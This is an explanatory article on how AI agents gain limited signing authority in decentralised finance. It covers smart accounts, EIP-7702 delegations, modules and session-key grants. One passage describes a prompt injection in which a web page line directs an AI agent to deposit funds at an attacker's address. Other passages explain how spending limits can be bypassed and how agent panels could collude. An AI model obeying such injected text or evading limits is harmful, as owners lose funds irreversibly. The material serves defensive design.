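# Delegated signing permissions and programmable wallets for AI agents in decentralised finance

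## Accounts, signatures and the path from an agent's decision to a transaction

Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services, mostly trading and lending, that run as programs on public blockchains such as Ethereum, without a bank or broker. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can call software tools over many steps, can use these services on a person's behalf. It needs a way to obtain digital signatures, because a blockchain accepts only signed instructions. A delegated signing permission gives the agent part of the authority to sign. A programmable wallet is an account whose code can limit what the agent does, for example by capping its spending or restricting it to a list of approved destinations.

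Here, the owner is the person or organisation whose assets the agent can move. An agent that asks the owner before every payment saves little work, but one with full control of an account can empty it in a single transaction. Most designs built so far fall between these extremes.

### Accounts, tokens and DeFi services

A blockchain is a ledger with matching copies kept by many computers, called nodes. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of Ethereum's official documentation, lists two kinds of account. One private key, which is a secret number, controls a key account (technically an externally owned account, or EOA), while code controls a contract account. Both can hold ether, Ethereum's own currency, and other tokens. Only a key account can start a transaction, and a contract account acts when a transaction calls it. Newer standards make this distinction less strict by letting an account's code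 determine which transactions it accepts. An account that works this way is called a smart account.

Wallet software derives a public key from the private key, and the account's address from the public key, using calculations that nobody can feasibly reverse. To sign a transaction, the software combines the private key with a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the transaction's exact contents. Any node can work out the signer's address from the signature and the hash alone. If someone changes the amount or the recipient after signing, the calculation yields a different address, so the signature doesn't authorise the altered transaction from the owner's account. The key has no spending limit, so anyone who copies it can do whatever the owner can.

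Every change to the ledger begins with a signed transaction, as Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* stresses. *Who Swept My ETH?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists its main fields as the sender, the recipient, an amount of ether, a gas limit, fee settings and calldata. The first four bytes of calldata identify the contract function to run, and the rest gives its arguments. Gas measures the computing work, which the sender pays for in ether. Each account also has a nonce, a running count of its transactions, which stops anyone from submitting the same signed transaction twice.

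A token is a list of balances inside a contract. Dollars on a blockchain are usually stablecoins, tokens such as USDC that an issuer tries to keep worth one dollar each. An allowance is permission, recorded in the token's contract, for another address to withdraw up to a stated amount.

Many decentralised exchanges hold two tokens in a pool and set the price by formula. In the simplest version, the product of the two reserves stays the same before and after a trade, ignoring fees. A pool with 100 ether and 300,000 USDC implies a price of $3,000 per ether. If a trader sells one ether to the pool, its ether reserve rises to 101, so its USDC reserve must fall to about 297,030, and the trader receives about 2,970 USDC. The gap between the expected and the received price is called slippage, and it grows with the size of the trade.

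Lending protocols also work through pools. Depositors earn interest, and borrowers lock up collateral worth more than they borrow. If the collateral falls too far in value, outsiders can repay part of the loan and take collateral at a profit. Interest rates change with supply and demand, which gives depositors a reason to move their deposits and to want software that does it for them.

### One request, step by step

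Suppose an owner types "move my idle dollars to the better-paying lending pool". *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) divides what happens next into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute and verify.

The agent's software reads the account's token balances and the interest rate in each pool. It adds them as text to the model's input, along with anything else the agent has fetched, such as a web page comparing pools. The model then writes a tool call, a short structured text that names a function (deposit) and its arguments (USDC, 5,000, Pool B). Before anything reaches the blockchain, the model has already decided what counts as "idle" and whether a high rate is still better when the pool is new and untested.

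Ordinary code turns the tool call into transactions, in this case two. The first is an approval that sets an allowance of 5,000 USDC for Pool B's contract. The second is a deposit call that lets the contract withdraw the tokens and credit the owner. USDC amounts are recorded in millionths of a dollar, so the amount in the calldata must be 5,000,000,000, and an error of one decimal place changes it tenfold. The code also adds the nonce, the gas limit and the fee. Well-designed systems then simulate the transactions on a copy of the current ledger and check the resulting balances.

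The finished transaction goes to whatever holds the key, which may be the agent's own process, the owner's phone or a separate signing service. Once it is signed, anyone who has the signed bytes can submit them to the network without the agent's involvement.

A node receives the transaction and passes it to other nodes, and the transaction waits in the mempool, a public pool of pending transactions. Being publicly visible does little harm to a deposit, but it can make a large trade expensive by exposing it to a sandwich attack, in which an observer buys ahead of the agent, lets the agent's purchase push the price up, and sells straight afterwards. Algithami considers agents especially easy targets because they repeat similar trades in a predictable pattern, and suggests private submission routes and strict limits on slippage.

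A validator, one of the computers that assemble blocks, then picks up the transaction. Validators usually favour transactions with higher fees. When the contract code runs, the token contract checks the balance and the allowance, and the pool contract records the deposit. If a check fails, the transaction reverts and its effects disappear, but the sender still pays for the gas. Cyfrin's *The lifecycle of a transaction* gives about 12 seconds for a transaction to enter a block and about 12.8 minutes until the block is final. After that, nobody can reverse the entry. The owner can request the deposit back from Pool B through a new transaction, but dollars sent to a thief's address come back only if the thief returns them. In the last stage, the agent's software reads the new balances and reports to the owner.

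The route varies a little between systems. With many smart accounts, a relay called a bundler checks signed requests, packs several into one transaction and pays the gas up front (Bărbieru, Captarencu and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the Power Consumption of ERC-4337 Bundling on Server Infrastructure*). Networks such as Base, which are built on Ethereum to make transactions cheaper, generally rely on an operator to order transactions and later post them to Ethereum in batches.

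### Where a limit can act

A limit can stop the transaction at three points on this path: before signing, at the moment of signing, and when contract code runs.

Before signing, the agent's own software can refuse a payment above $1,000, compare Pool B's address with an approved list, or show the owner a preview and wait. Checks at this point can use the most information, including the original request and the web page the model read. But they restrict only the software that runs them, so an attacker who breaks into the agent's machine and finds the private key there can sign a transaction without running the checks.

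Keeping the key out of the agent's reach provides the protection at the moment of signing. A signing service holds the key and checks each request against a set of rules, called a signing policy, before producing a signature. A hijacked agent can still request a bad transaction, but the service can refuse to sign it. The owner has to trust whoever runs the service, and the ledger does not record the policy, so a signature that broke the rules looks like any other. Algithami notes that the agent cannot work without a policy service that must take part in every signature, but that making its participation optional leaves the policy merely advisory.

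When contract code runs, every node performs the same check and must reach the same result. A smart account can reject a call to a contract that is not on its approved list, and an exchange contract can reject a trade that returns less than a stated minimum. A limit in the account's code can hold even after an attacker has taken control of the agent, its machine and its signing credential, provided the credential cannot change the rules. The code can compare 5,000 with a ceiling, but it has no access to the conversation that led to that number. An ordinary key account has no code of its own, so any check at this stage must come from the contracts it calls.

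### Valid transactions that the owner did not authorise

Before a node accepts the deposit, it checks that the signature matches the account, that the nonce is the next in order and that the balance covers the gas. The contracts then apply their own conditions. A transaction that passes all these checks is valid, but it is still unauthorised if it falls outside what the owner meant to permit. Nodes cannot check for this because no field in a transaction records the owner's purpose.

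Prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text placed in its input as an instruction, can produce a validly signed transaction that the owner did not intend. Suppose a web page comparing pools contains a line telling AI systems to deposit at a certain address, and the model follows it. The tool call has the usual form, the code builds an ordinary transaction and the owner's real key signs it. On the ledger, this theft may differ from a proper deposit only in the address. A model error can produce the same result, for example if the model confuses two pools with similar names.

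*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem more generally. In any automated decision, a user may doubt that the program reflects their intent, that it ran on the right input, or that the output really came from that program and input. Blockchains and related tools can give strong assurance about the output. An oracle service can help with the input by showing that a figure came from a particular website, but it cannot show that the figure is correct. There is no comparable way to certify that the program reflects the user's intent.

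Code can enforce the part of the purpose that the owner writes down beforehand. A contract can check a rule such as "only Pool A or Pool B, and at most 5,000 USDC a week". Enforcing "the better-paying pool" is harder because it requires a trustworthy source of rates and a definition of "better" that accounts for risk. As part of a research agenda, Algithami proposes the Transaction Intent Schema, a standard format for stating goals and constraints, and the Policy Decision Record, which lists the rules a transaction passed and which the signer verifies before signing. These would leave much better evidence after a loss, but a person or model would still have to translate the owner's wish into the schema, and the later checks would not catch a mistake in that translation.

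### Five levels of authority

Algithami's survey also helps sort agents by how much they may do. The literature search ran from October to December 2025 and covered academic databases, preprints, Ethereum's improvement proposals and industry documentation. It returned 3,270 records, of which 1,114 were duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts cut the remaining 2,156 to 614, and a full reading cut those to 317. The most common reason for rejection at the full reading was too little technical detail about how the agent connected to the blockchain, which ruled out 112 works. To qualify, a work needed an AI component that did more than follow fixed rules, a connection to a live blockchain, and a description of the interface between them.

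The 317 works fall into five patterns of rising authority.

| Pattern | What the agent may do | Main danger in Algithami's account |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | Read chain data and report on it | False or outdated data |
| Simulation and intent generation | Draft a transaction and preview its effects for a person to sign | The person approves a misleading draft |
| Delegated execution | Act alone within limits on scope, amount and time | Gaps or bugs in the limits |
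| Autonomous signing | Build, sign and submit transactions with broad authority | Compromise of the key or the agent |
| Multi-agent workflows | Propose, check or execute as one of several agents | Collusion between agents |

Delegated execution and autonomous signing both let an agent transact without a person approving each transaction, but they differ in the authority behind the signature and where its limits are enforced. Under delegated execution, the agent typically holds a session key, a separate key that the owner's smart account accepts only within limits enforced by contract code. Under autonomous signing, the agent can obtain signatures that carry the account's general authority, and the limits are mostly enforced off the blockchain, by the signing service and its policy. Algithami is inconsistent about how tight those limits are, describing the agent's authority as "full (policy-constrained)"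 in a summary table but referring to "minimal transaction-level constraints" in a later comparison.

The difference matters most after a break-in. With delegated execution, the code caps the loss, as long as the owner chose the limits well and the contract has no bug. The loss under autonomous signing depends on whether the signing service runs separately from the agent. If both use the same cloud credentials, one intrusion can compromise both. Developers accept this risk for speed and flexibility, because contract rules are slow and sometimes costly to change when markets move.

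Multi-agent workflows are meant to avoid relying on a single agent's judgement. One agent proposes a transaction, others test it and cast their votes on the blockchain, and an executor with no discretion carries out the transaction if it is approved. The vote protects the owner only if the voters can fail independently. Algithami warns elsewhere in the survey that agents built on similar language models may make the same errors, so a panel of such agents could approve a bad transaction together.

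The taxonomy describes designs well but is weaker evidence about practice. A single coder classified the 85 systems that Algithami examined in detail, working largely from their documentation, and the counts do not measure how many owners use each pattern.

### What agent wallets do in 2026

Transaction records give a rough idea of how agents use wallets. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 605 wallets on Base, Celo and BNB Smart Chain. The wallets were linked to registered agent identities that publish tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside software. Between 1 January and 1 August 2026, 445 of them sent 87,359 successful transactions. Exchange trades made up 14.97%, token transfers 12.04%, transfers of a network's own currency 11.20% and token approvals 9.32%. Lending calls, such as the deposit followed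 above, made up only 0.43%, or 373 transactions. Their true share may be higher, because 51.98% of the transactions were contract calls that the researchers could not classify.

These figures cover wallets linked to agents, not only wallets run by agents. Where an identity had no separate agent wallet on record, Jin and colleagues used its owner's address, so a person may have sent some of those transactions by hand.

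Agents also pay for data and online services. The main protocol that researchers can observe is x402, in which a web server answers a request with a price, the client signs a stablecoin payment, and an intermediary submits it and covers the gas. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million such payments on Base over 30 days, with an average value of 5.5 cents. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that this volume reflects wide adoption. The researchers traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million. In 21.20% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money circled within a closed group. Another 63.78% moved between wallets that shared a funder or a telltale address pattern, which could be staged activity or a platform's internal bookkeeping. The researchers could show that only $187,861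 reached a service they could name, and they estimated that independent payments totalled no more than about $20.3 million. The ledger does not record who or what controls a payment, so even the independent ones could come from a simple script rather than an agent.

Registrations are no better as a measure. Jin and colleagues found 386,665 agent identities in August 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for listing agents on a blockchain. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which covers registrations up to 13 May, found a valid registration file for only 29.3% of the agents on Ethereum and 26.9% of those on Base. The counts also conflict, with about 51,000 agents on Base in May but 40,591 in August. A cumulative total should not fall, so the two studies must use different counting methods.

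Figures for smart accounts are larger but cover a different population. Li and colleagues counted 6.68 million valid account delegations on Ethereum, made by 1.85 million key accounts between May 2025 and the end of February 2026. An account delegation points a key account at contract code, and many of its uses involve no AI. About 70% of these delegations pointed at contracts that forward incoming ether to a thief, so the total greatly overstates deliberate use of programmable wallets in general.

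## Wallets that run code: smart accounts and upgraded key accounts

An owner can use contract code to limit an agent in two ways. They can open a smart account, which is a new contract with its own address, and move assets into it, or they can keep an existing key account and attach code to it through an account delegation.

Ethereum's *ERC-4337* sets out how smart accounts receive and pay for transactions. Buterin, Wilson and colleagues proposed account delegations in *EIP-7702* (2024), a change to Ethereum itself that went live in May 2025. A core EIP (Ethereum Improvement Proposal) changes the rules that every node runs, while an ERC is a convention among wallets and applications that nodes do not enforce.

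### How a smart account handles a request

A contract cannot start a transaction, so a smart account needs someone else's key account to start one for it. Under ERC-4337, the agent's software writes a UserOperation, a signed request used in place of a transaction, and sends it to a bundler. The bundler sends a batch of these requests in one transaction to the EntryPoint, a single shared contract that runs each account's validation code and then carries out the requests that pass. Alchemy's *What is account abstraction* dates the EntryPoint's launch on Ethereum's main network to 1 March 2023.

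Suppose the deposit of 5,000 USDC into Pool B now comes from a smart account. The UserOperation contains the account's address, a nonce, gas limits, a maximum fee, calldata and a signature. The calldata can hold both the approval and the deposit, so the two calls succeed or fail together. The signature applies to a hash of the other fields, the EntryPoint's address and the network's chain ID, so a bundler can't change the amount and nobody can replay the request on another network. ERC-4337 lets each account define its own signature check, which might require the owner key, two keys out of three, or a session key within set limits.

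The nonce has two parts, a 192-bit key and a 64-bit sequence number, and each key has its own queue. An account can reserve one queue for administrative requests, so the owner can remove an agent's permission without waiting behind the agent's requests.

The bundler runs the validation code on a copy of the ledger when the request arrives, again when it picks the request for a bundle, and once more on the whole bundle. It drops any request that fails, because it pays the gas for the bundle and recovers only what the EntryPoint collects.

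The EntryPoint goes through the bundle twice. On the first pass, it calls each account's validateUserOp function. The account's code must confirm that the caller is the EntryPoint, check the signature and top up the account's fee deposit if it is too small. It can also return a start time and an end time for the request. On the second pass, the EntryPoint sends each account its calldata, and the account calls the USDC contract and then Pool B.

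The EntryPoint refunds unused gas after each account's calls and pays the bundler at the end. If at least 40,000 of the gas reserved for execution goes unused, the EntryPoint deducts 10% of that unused gas from the refund. An agent that reserves 500,000 gas for execution and uses 200,000 therefore pays for 230,000.

A paymaster is a contract that covers the gas for someone else's UserOperation, so an agent's account needs no ether. The EntryPoint calls the paymaster's validation function, charges the gas to the paymaster's deposit and can call the paymaster again after execution, for example to let it collect USDC from the account. The paymaster still owes the gas when execution reverts, so a sponsor pays for each failed trade an agent sends. Sponsors may also pay slightly more than for ordinary transactions because popular bundlers add 5% to the network fee, according to Bărbieru and colleagues.

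All of these accounts rely on the EntryPoint to call them only after their own validation has passed. A bug in the EntryPoint could bypass the limits in every account. The designers accepted this concentration of risk because auditors can then examine one contract very closely and have less to check in each account.

### Why price checks wait until execution

A node can check an ordinary transaction with little computation, using the signature, nonce and sender's balance. A smart account's validation code could depend on almost anything, so a request that passes a bundler's test might fail a few seconds later, and nobody would pay for the work. Attackers could flood the network with such requests.

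Ethereum's *ERC-7562* therefore restricts what validation code may read. It bars instructions that fetch the block's timestamp, number or base fee, among others. A check that the block number equals 12345, for example, could pass while the bundler tests it and fail in every later block. Validation code may read the account's own storage and the entries for its address in other contracts, such as its balance in a typical token contract.

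These rules stop validation code from reading an exchange pool's reserves or a price feed's current value, because many accounts could depend on the same entry. If 2,000 pending requests all checked the ether price during validation, one price update could invalidate all of them. When each request depends only on its own account's data, an attacker has to change a separate entry for each request, which uses at least 5,000 gas per entry, or 10 million gas for all 2,000.

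Expiry dates work even though validation code cannot read the clock. The code returns the end time, which is checked against the current time outside the account.

Bundlers enforce these rules off the blockchain, and some may accept looser ones. An owner could therefore find or run a bundler that allows price checks during validation, but the checks would be unreliable. The EntryPoint validates every request in a bundle before executing any, so another account's trade could move the price after the check.

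Execution has no such restrictions. Suppose an agent sells one ether to the pool described earlier, expecting about 2,970 USDC, and the owner will accept no less than 2,950. The account's code can record its USDC balance before the trade, compare it with the balance afterwards, and revert the trade if the increase is below 2,950. The owner then keeps the ether and loses only the gas. Each failed retry costs gas again, whereas a request that fails the bundler's validation test costs the account nothing.

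### Modules and the power to move funds

Many developers now split a smart account into a small core and separate contracts, called modules, that the owner can add or remove. Ethereum's ERC-7579 defines four types of module, so that a module written for one account can work in another. ERC-7780 extends ERC-7579 by splitting validation into smaller modules. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a rival standard, ERC-6900, which divides an account's functions differently.

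| Module type | What it does | Can it move funds? |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | Decides whether the account accepts a UserOperation | Not directly, but one that accepts forged signatures lets anyone control the account |
| Executor | Makes calls as the account, without a new UserOperation from it | Yes |
| Hook | Runs checks before and after execution | No, but it can block every transaction |
| Fallback handler | Responds to calls for functions that the account's core lacks | Not by design, but weak access control can allow unauthorised calls |

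An executor needs the closest scrutiny. The account checks that the caller is an installed executor and then makes whatever call it requests. The executor's code determines who can trigger it and might not require a signature from the owner or the agent.

An executor can bypass a spending limit that a validator enforces. Suppose a validator caps an agent's session key at 1,000 USDC a day, and the owner later installs an executor that moves deposits between lending pools. The executor's calls enter the account through a different function, so the validator doesn't check them. If a bug in the executor lets outsiders choose where the funds go, someone can take 50,000 USDC in one call despite the cap.

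Putting the cap in a hook covers both routes, because an account that supports hooks must run them around both UserOperations and executor calls. However, ERC-7579 makes hooks optional, and it recommends but does not require running them when the account installs or removes a module. Some accounts also let their own address install modules so that the owner can batch several changes. If such an account applies stricter checks to installation requests, a caller may be able to avoid them by placing the installation inside a call from the account to itself.

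The most dangerous execution mode is delegatecall, which runs another contract's code inside the account with access to the account's storage. That storage may include the list of installed modules and hooks, so hostile code could delete the hook that enforces a spending cap. *CARE* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a different modular design. In one test, the researchers deliberately registered a hostile module and ran it through the host contract, and the module overwrote part of the host's storage. Controlling which module ran did not let the host limit what that module did. An ERC-7579 account doesn't have to support delegatecall, and refusing it removes this risk.

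A spending limit can also fail without a hostile module. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an audit by the security firm Quantstamp, which found that particular sequences of calls could bypass a spending limit.

A bad module may be difficult to remove. Its uninstall function can revert every time, which keeps the module in the account unless the account's code handles that failure. A malicious hook can freeze the account by reverting before every transaction. Blocking changes also has legitimate uses. OpenZeppelin, which publishes libraries of contract code, suggests combining an executor with hooks to stop anyone from removing certain permissions. Another standard, ERC-7484, provides a registry where outside reviewers can vouch for individual modules. Modules that each receive a favourable review may still be unsafe together, as the example of the validator and the executor shows.

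### Attaching code to an existing key account

To upgrade a key account under EIP-7702, the owner signs a chain identifier, the address of the contract whose code the account should run, and the account's current nonce. These items and the signature form an authorisation tuple. Anyone can submit the tuple in a new type of transaction and pay the gas. Li and colleagues found that the upgraded account itself submitted only 19.19% of delegations, excluding those to contracts that steal incoming ether.

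Each node works out the signer's address from the signature. It checks that the chain identifier and nonce match, and that the account has either no code or an earlier account delegation. It then sets the account's code field to the 3-byte marker 0xef0100 followed by the chosen contract's 20-byte address. Ethereum bans 0xef as an instruction, which distinguishes the marker from ordinary contract code. The account's nonce rises by one, which prevents anyone from reusing the tuple on that chain.

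From then on, whenever someone calls the account, nodes fetch the code at the listed address and run it with the account's own address, balance and storage.

The marker stays until a new tuple changes it or a tuple naming the zero address clears it, even if the rest of the transaction that delivered it fails. An early draft erased the code at the end of each transaction, but Buterin and colleagues dropped this because they wanted developers to build full wallets rather than one-off scripts. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the delegation persistent in one passage and limited to a single transaction in another, but only the first description matches the EIP.

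A tuple with a chain identifier of zero can be used on every network that supports EIP-7702 where the account's nonce also matches. This suits a wallet maker that has put the same code at the same address on every network. In other cases, the address in the tuple could hold different code on some networks, and Qi and colleagues show that one deceptive signature can compromise an account on several networks. Unused accounts are especially exposed because their nonce is zero on every network.

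Setting up the wallet takes a separate call after the code is attached, and an observer could make that call first and register their own key. Buterin and colleagues therefore tell wallet developers to accept setup data only if the account's original key has signed it.

EIP-7702 has no permission system, and the attached code has unrestricted access to the account, so any limit on an agent must come from that code or from modules that work with it. Buterin and colleagues therefore want wallets to audit and choose the code, and they warn against letting applications request signatures on tuples. An account running suitable code can also use the ERC-4337 system, including paymasters and session keys. A bundler can deliver the tuple and execute the account's UserOperation in the same transaction.

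### The original key still works

Suppose the code attached to a key account limits withdrawals to 1,000 USDC a day. Someone with the account's original private key signs an ordinary transaction telling the USDC contract to transfer 50,000 USDC. Nodes check the signature, nonce and gas balance as they would for any key account, then run the USDC contract's code. Neither step calls the code attached to the account, so the limit isn't applied.

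EIP-7702 deliberately lets upgraded key accounts start transactions, by adding an exception to Ethereum's rule against addresses with code doing so. Safe, which makes smart accounts, notes in its documentation that the private key remains usable after the upgrade. The key's holder can also replace the code by signing a new tuple.

The original key can bypass every rule in the attached code, including spending caps, lists of approved destinations and requirements for two signatures. An agent should have only a session key. If the original key is also on the agent's machine, an attacker who takes over that machine can ignore the session key's limits. An attacker who obtains an old backup of the original key can do the same.

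A smart account doesn't automatically solve this problem. *Write-Domain Separation and Non-Custodial Enforcement* (2026) argues formally that when one owner key controls an ERC-4337 account, the validation code can refuse some requests but cannot block every transfer, because the owner can replace the code. But the owner key must act through the account's existing code, so developers can require a waiting period or another person's signature before the rules change. The argument does not cover accounts that require several signatures or have locks controlled by outsiders.

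Under EIP-7702, an upgraded key account cannot remove the original key's authority over it. A later Ethereum proposal would let wallet code permanently disable that authority by writing a different marker, 0xef0101, though the code could still update itself. Unless Ethereum adopts such a change, owners have to protect the original key as carefully as they did before the upgrade.

### Comparing the two routes

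| | Smart account | Upgraded key account |
|---|---|---|
| Address | New, so the owner must move assets to it | Unchanged, so assets stay where they are |
| Deployment | A factory contract creates the account, often with its first UserOperation | A signed tuple points to existing code, and a separate call sets it up |
| Revocation | The owner removes a key or module through the account's code | The owner can do the same, or clear all the code with a new tuple |
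| Owner key | Must follow the account's rules, which can require a delay or more signatures | Can bypass or replace the rules |

Moving to a new address can be awkward for someone who already has deposits and loans tied to the old one, but the owner can calculate a smart account's address and send funds there before creating the account. The address must depend on the account's initial credentials, so that a stranger who creates the account first can't install a different key.

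Clearing an upgraded account's code quickly disables every session key that relies on it but leaves the account's storage intact. If the owner later reattaches the same wallet code, old permissions could become active again unless the code prevents it. Buterin and colleagues recommend clearing the storage before switching contracts if there is any doubt. Ethereum has no built-in command for this, so it requires a special contract.

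Anyone can call an upgraded account's code, and a call could drain the ether the account needs for its pending transactions. Buterin and colleagues therefore advise nodes to hold only one pending transaction from such an account at a time. An agent that trades often using ordinary transactions may have to wait for each one to enter a block, or combine several actions in a batch.

### Standards and adoption in 2026

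EIP-7702 is part of Ethereum's protocol, and developers can deploy ERC-4337 on any compatible network without changing that network's rules. ERC-7579 is less settled, and its security section opens with a note that the subject needs more discussion. ERC-8286, a 2026 proposal, would extend ERC-7579 modules to EIP-8141, a design that builds programmable validation into the protocol. Owners could then keep using the same kinds of module if Ethereum moves beyond ERC-4337.

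Li and colleagues counted 200,521 valid account delegations on Ethereum's main network in May 2025. Monthly totals then stayed between about 329,000 and 420,000 through February 2026, except in October 2025, when they reached 3.51 million. Most of that month's delegations came from attackers who attached theft contracts to accounts in large batches, partly by using leaked private keys, to take any ether that arrived later. Excluding the theft contracts that Li and colleagues identified, the ten-month total was about 2.01 million. Trust Wallet's contract received 472,467 delegations from 163,619 accounts, MetaMask's received 182,205 from 175,618, and Ambire's received 177,938 from 168,189. The number of accounts measures adoption better than the number of delegations, because Trust Wallet accounts delegated nearly three times each on average.

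Estimates across several networks are much higher but harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues report 2 to 3 million delegations a day on major chains, but the chart they cite for this figure counts transactions. Bărbieru and colleagues report more than 2.5 million UserOperations from upgraded key accounts in one week in late June 2026, up from 1 million a week at the end of 2025. That week, upgraded accounts were also involved in more than 176 million transactions outside ERC-4337, so UserOperations made up only about 1.4% of the combined activity. None of these figures separates AI agents from other users.

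Bărbieru and colleagues suspect that a shortage of bundlers partly explains the low share. They count at most 15 officially documented bundlers on any major network, and three or four handle more than half the activity on each. They didn't test this explanation. Another plausible one is that many users don't need a bundler, because EIP-7702 already lets wallets batch calls and have someone else pay the gas without ERC-4337. The concentration still matters to an owner whose agent relies on a bundler. A bundler can't alter a signed UserOperation, but it can delay or ignore it, and an agent trying to repay a loan before liquidation may then need another bundler.

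## Granting an agent limited authority: session keys and delegations

An owner with a smart account or an upgraded key account can give an agent a session key instead of the owner key. The grant must specify which account the session key can act for, what it can do and for how long, and a contract must check those terms each time the agent uses the key.

Two draft standards for Ethereum wallets cover different parts of this process. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines how an application asks a wallet for a permission. *ERC-7710* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024) defines how the delegate, the address that receives the permission, later uses it. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, has a system built on both drafts.

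### From a new key to a signed grant

Suppose an application runs a trading agent for the owner. The agent's software generates a new private key and works out its address. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions (ERC-7715)* calls the account at this address a session account. It is used only to request and use permissions, and it holds no tokens. Someone who steals its key gets the authority the owner granted that account, but not the owner key.

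The application can first ask the wallet which kinds of permission and rule it supports. It then sends a request with the following fields.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| chainId | The network on which the permission applies |
| from | The owner's account, which the application may leave blank so that the owner can choose one |
| to | The delegate, normally the session account |
| permission | The type of permission, its figures, and a flag for whether the wallet may adjust them |
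| rules | Further conditions, of which the draft defines only an expiry time |

The wallet displays the request, and the owner approves or rejects it. If the owner approves, the wallet returns the terms it granted and the address of a delegation manager, the contract that will check the agent's authority. It also returns a string of data called the context, which the agent must present each time it acts. If an account involved in the grant doesn't exist on the blockchain yet, the wallet includes the data for creating it.

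The grant ends when it expires or the owner revokes it. An older request format, which a developer copied into a discussion thread on *ERC-7715*, had a required expiry field, a "signer" field and a list of permissions. The current draft replaces "signer" with "to", puts one permission in each request and makes expiry an optional rule, so an application can ask for authority with no end date. MetaMask's *What's new in v1.0.0?* lists matching changes to its developer tools, and software written for the old format needs updating.

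### Sending 0.5 ether from a one-hour allowance

Isailovic and colleagues give an example in which an application run by Alice asks Bob for permission to spend his ether. It sends the wallet a request with Bob's address in "from", its own session account in "to" and the permission type "native-token-allowance". The amount is 0x0DE0B6B3A7640000, which is hexadecimal for 10^18 wei, or one ether. The application sets the expiry to one hour (3,600 seconds) after it builds the request, so any time Bob spends deciding shortens the useful life of the permission.

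Bob approves, and the wallet returns the context and the delegation manager's address. The application then specifies the call for Bob's account to make. The call has a target address, an amount of 0x06F05B59D3B20000 wei (half an ether), and empty calldata, because a plain transfer runs no contract function. The application also sets the execution mode to 32 zero bytes, which stands for a single call.

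The session account then sends an ordinary transaction that calls the delegation manager's redeemDelegations function with three lists, one each for the contexts, the modes and the calls. The manager checks that the context gives this sender authority for this call. If it does, the manager calls Bob's account, which sends the half ether. The session account signs the transaction and pays the gas, and Bob doesn't have to be online.

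In the published example, the target is Bob's own address, so sending the ether doesn't change his balance. The application could pay someone else by using a different address, and Bob's approval wouldn't prevent this because the request doesn't specify a recipient.

The draft also doesn't specify what happens to the other half ether. It uses "native-token-allowance" in examples but leaves the definition of permission types to other standards. MetaMask's *Advanced Permissions reference* defines that type as a cap on the total transferred. Under that definition, the application could send another 0.5 ether before the hour ends, but an attempt to send 0.6 would fail.

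### What the drafts leave to each wallet

The adjustment flag is less protective than it may seem, because it lets a wallet grant a larger permission than the application requested. When the flag is true, the wallet may "attenuate" the request, which Isailovic and colleagues define as "reduce or increase". An owner who finds one ether too much can lower the amount, but the wallet can also raise it. When the flag is false, the owner can only accept the application's figures or refuse the request. The draft gives the example of a payment that needs a certain allowance to go through.

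Applications therefore need to read the terms that come back. In the draft's own example, the sample request is for 500 million wei, forbids adjustment and includes an expiry time, but the reply grants 65,536 times as much, marks the permission as adjustable and contains no expiry. The larger amount is still only about 0.00003 ether, and the mismatch is probably an editing mistake. But agent software that ignored a similar change in a real reply could hold far more authority than its developer intended.

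Comparing the terms in the reply with the request still doesn't prove what the agent can do, because the delegation manager acts on the context rather than those terms. ERC-7715 leaves the context's format to the wallet, and the newer text of ERC-7710 leaves it to each delegation manager. An application that doesn't know the format can use a context but can't read the limits inside it. Auditors have the same problem and must study each manager's code.

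An application could also request one permission and receive another if two wallet makers use the same name for different permissions. Isailovic and colleagues considered giving each permission type a unique identifier but chose to require that other standards define the types.

McPeck and colleagues specify even less about the delegation itself. ERC-7710 has no standard list of fields for a delegation and no standard set of caveats, the conditions that a contract checks when the agent uses it. The standard also does not cover how the agent obtains the delegation. This lets an agent use the same function with managers that work quite differently inside. An earlier version required every account to have a particular function for the manager to call, which would have excluded most existing smart accounts. McPeck and colleagues dropped that requirement and made each manager responsible for calling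 its accounts correctly.

Their text describes the delegation manager as a "singleton", or one shared contract. The newer text allows several managers with different code and lets an account act as its own manager. An owner therefore can't assume that a favourable audit of one ERC-7710 manager applies to another. The choice of manager matters because a manager can move the account's funds, like the executor modules described earlier.

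The newer text also calls for applications to simulate each use of a delegation before submitting it. Simulation covers the whole path, including the account's balance and any revocation, so it is a good test of whether a particular call would succeed at that moment. It doesn't show what else the delegation permits. For example, a 0.5 ether transfer could pass simulation whether the delegation has a limit of one ether or no limit.

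### Signed delegations and caveats in MetaMask's framework

MetaMask's Delegation Framework, a set of contracts for ERC-7710, defines the missing structure. A delegation records the account granting authority, the delegate, the source of the authority and a list of caveats. Each caveat points to a contract that enforces it and includes the terms to check, such as a maximum amount. The owner signs the delegation off the blockchain, which costs no gas, and sends it to the agent.

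MetaMask's *Delegation Manager* describes the checks that follow when the agent submits the record with a proposed call:

1. The manager confirms that the sender is the named delegate.
2. It verifies the signatures and checks that nobody has disabled the delegation.
3. It runs each caveat's check on the proposed call.
4. It tells the owner's account to make the call.
5. It runs each caveat's second check on the result.

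If a required check fails, the call has no effect. The check before execution suits limits on the proposed call's contents, such as its target or amount. The check after execution can compare balances, which is useful because some token contracts don't revert when a transfer fails and the manager doesn't inspect a call's outcome on its own. MetaMask therefore recommends a caveat that compares the recipient's balance before and after a token transfer.

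The manager verifies signatures when the agent uses the delegation, so it can stop working after a change to the owner's account. In MetaMask's example, Alice signs a delegation from an account that needs one signature and later changes the account to require two out of three signatures. The old delegation fails because it has only one.

To revoke a delegation, the owner has to record the cancellation in the manager contract, which checks for it in the second step. This requires a transaction and costs gas. Deleting the owner's copy of the signed record does not revoke the delegation, because the agent keeps its own copy.

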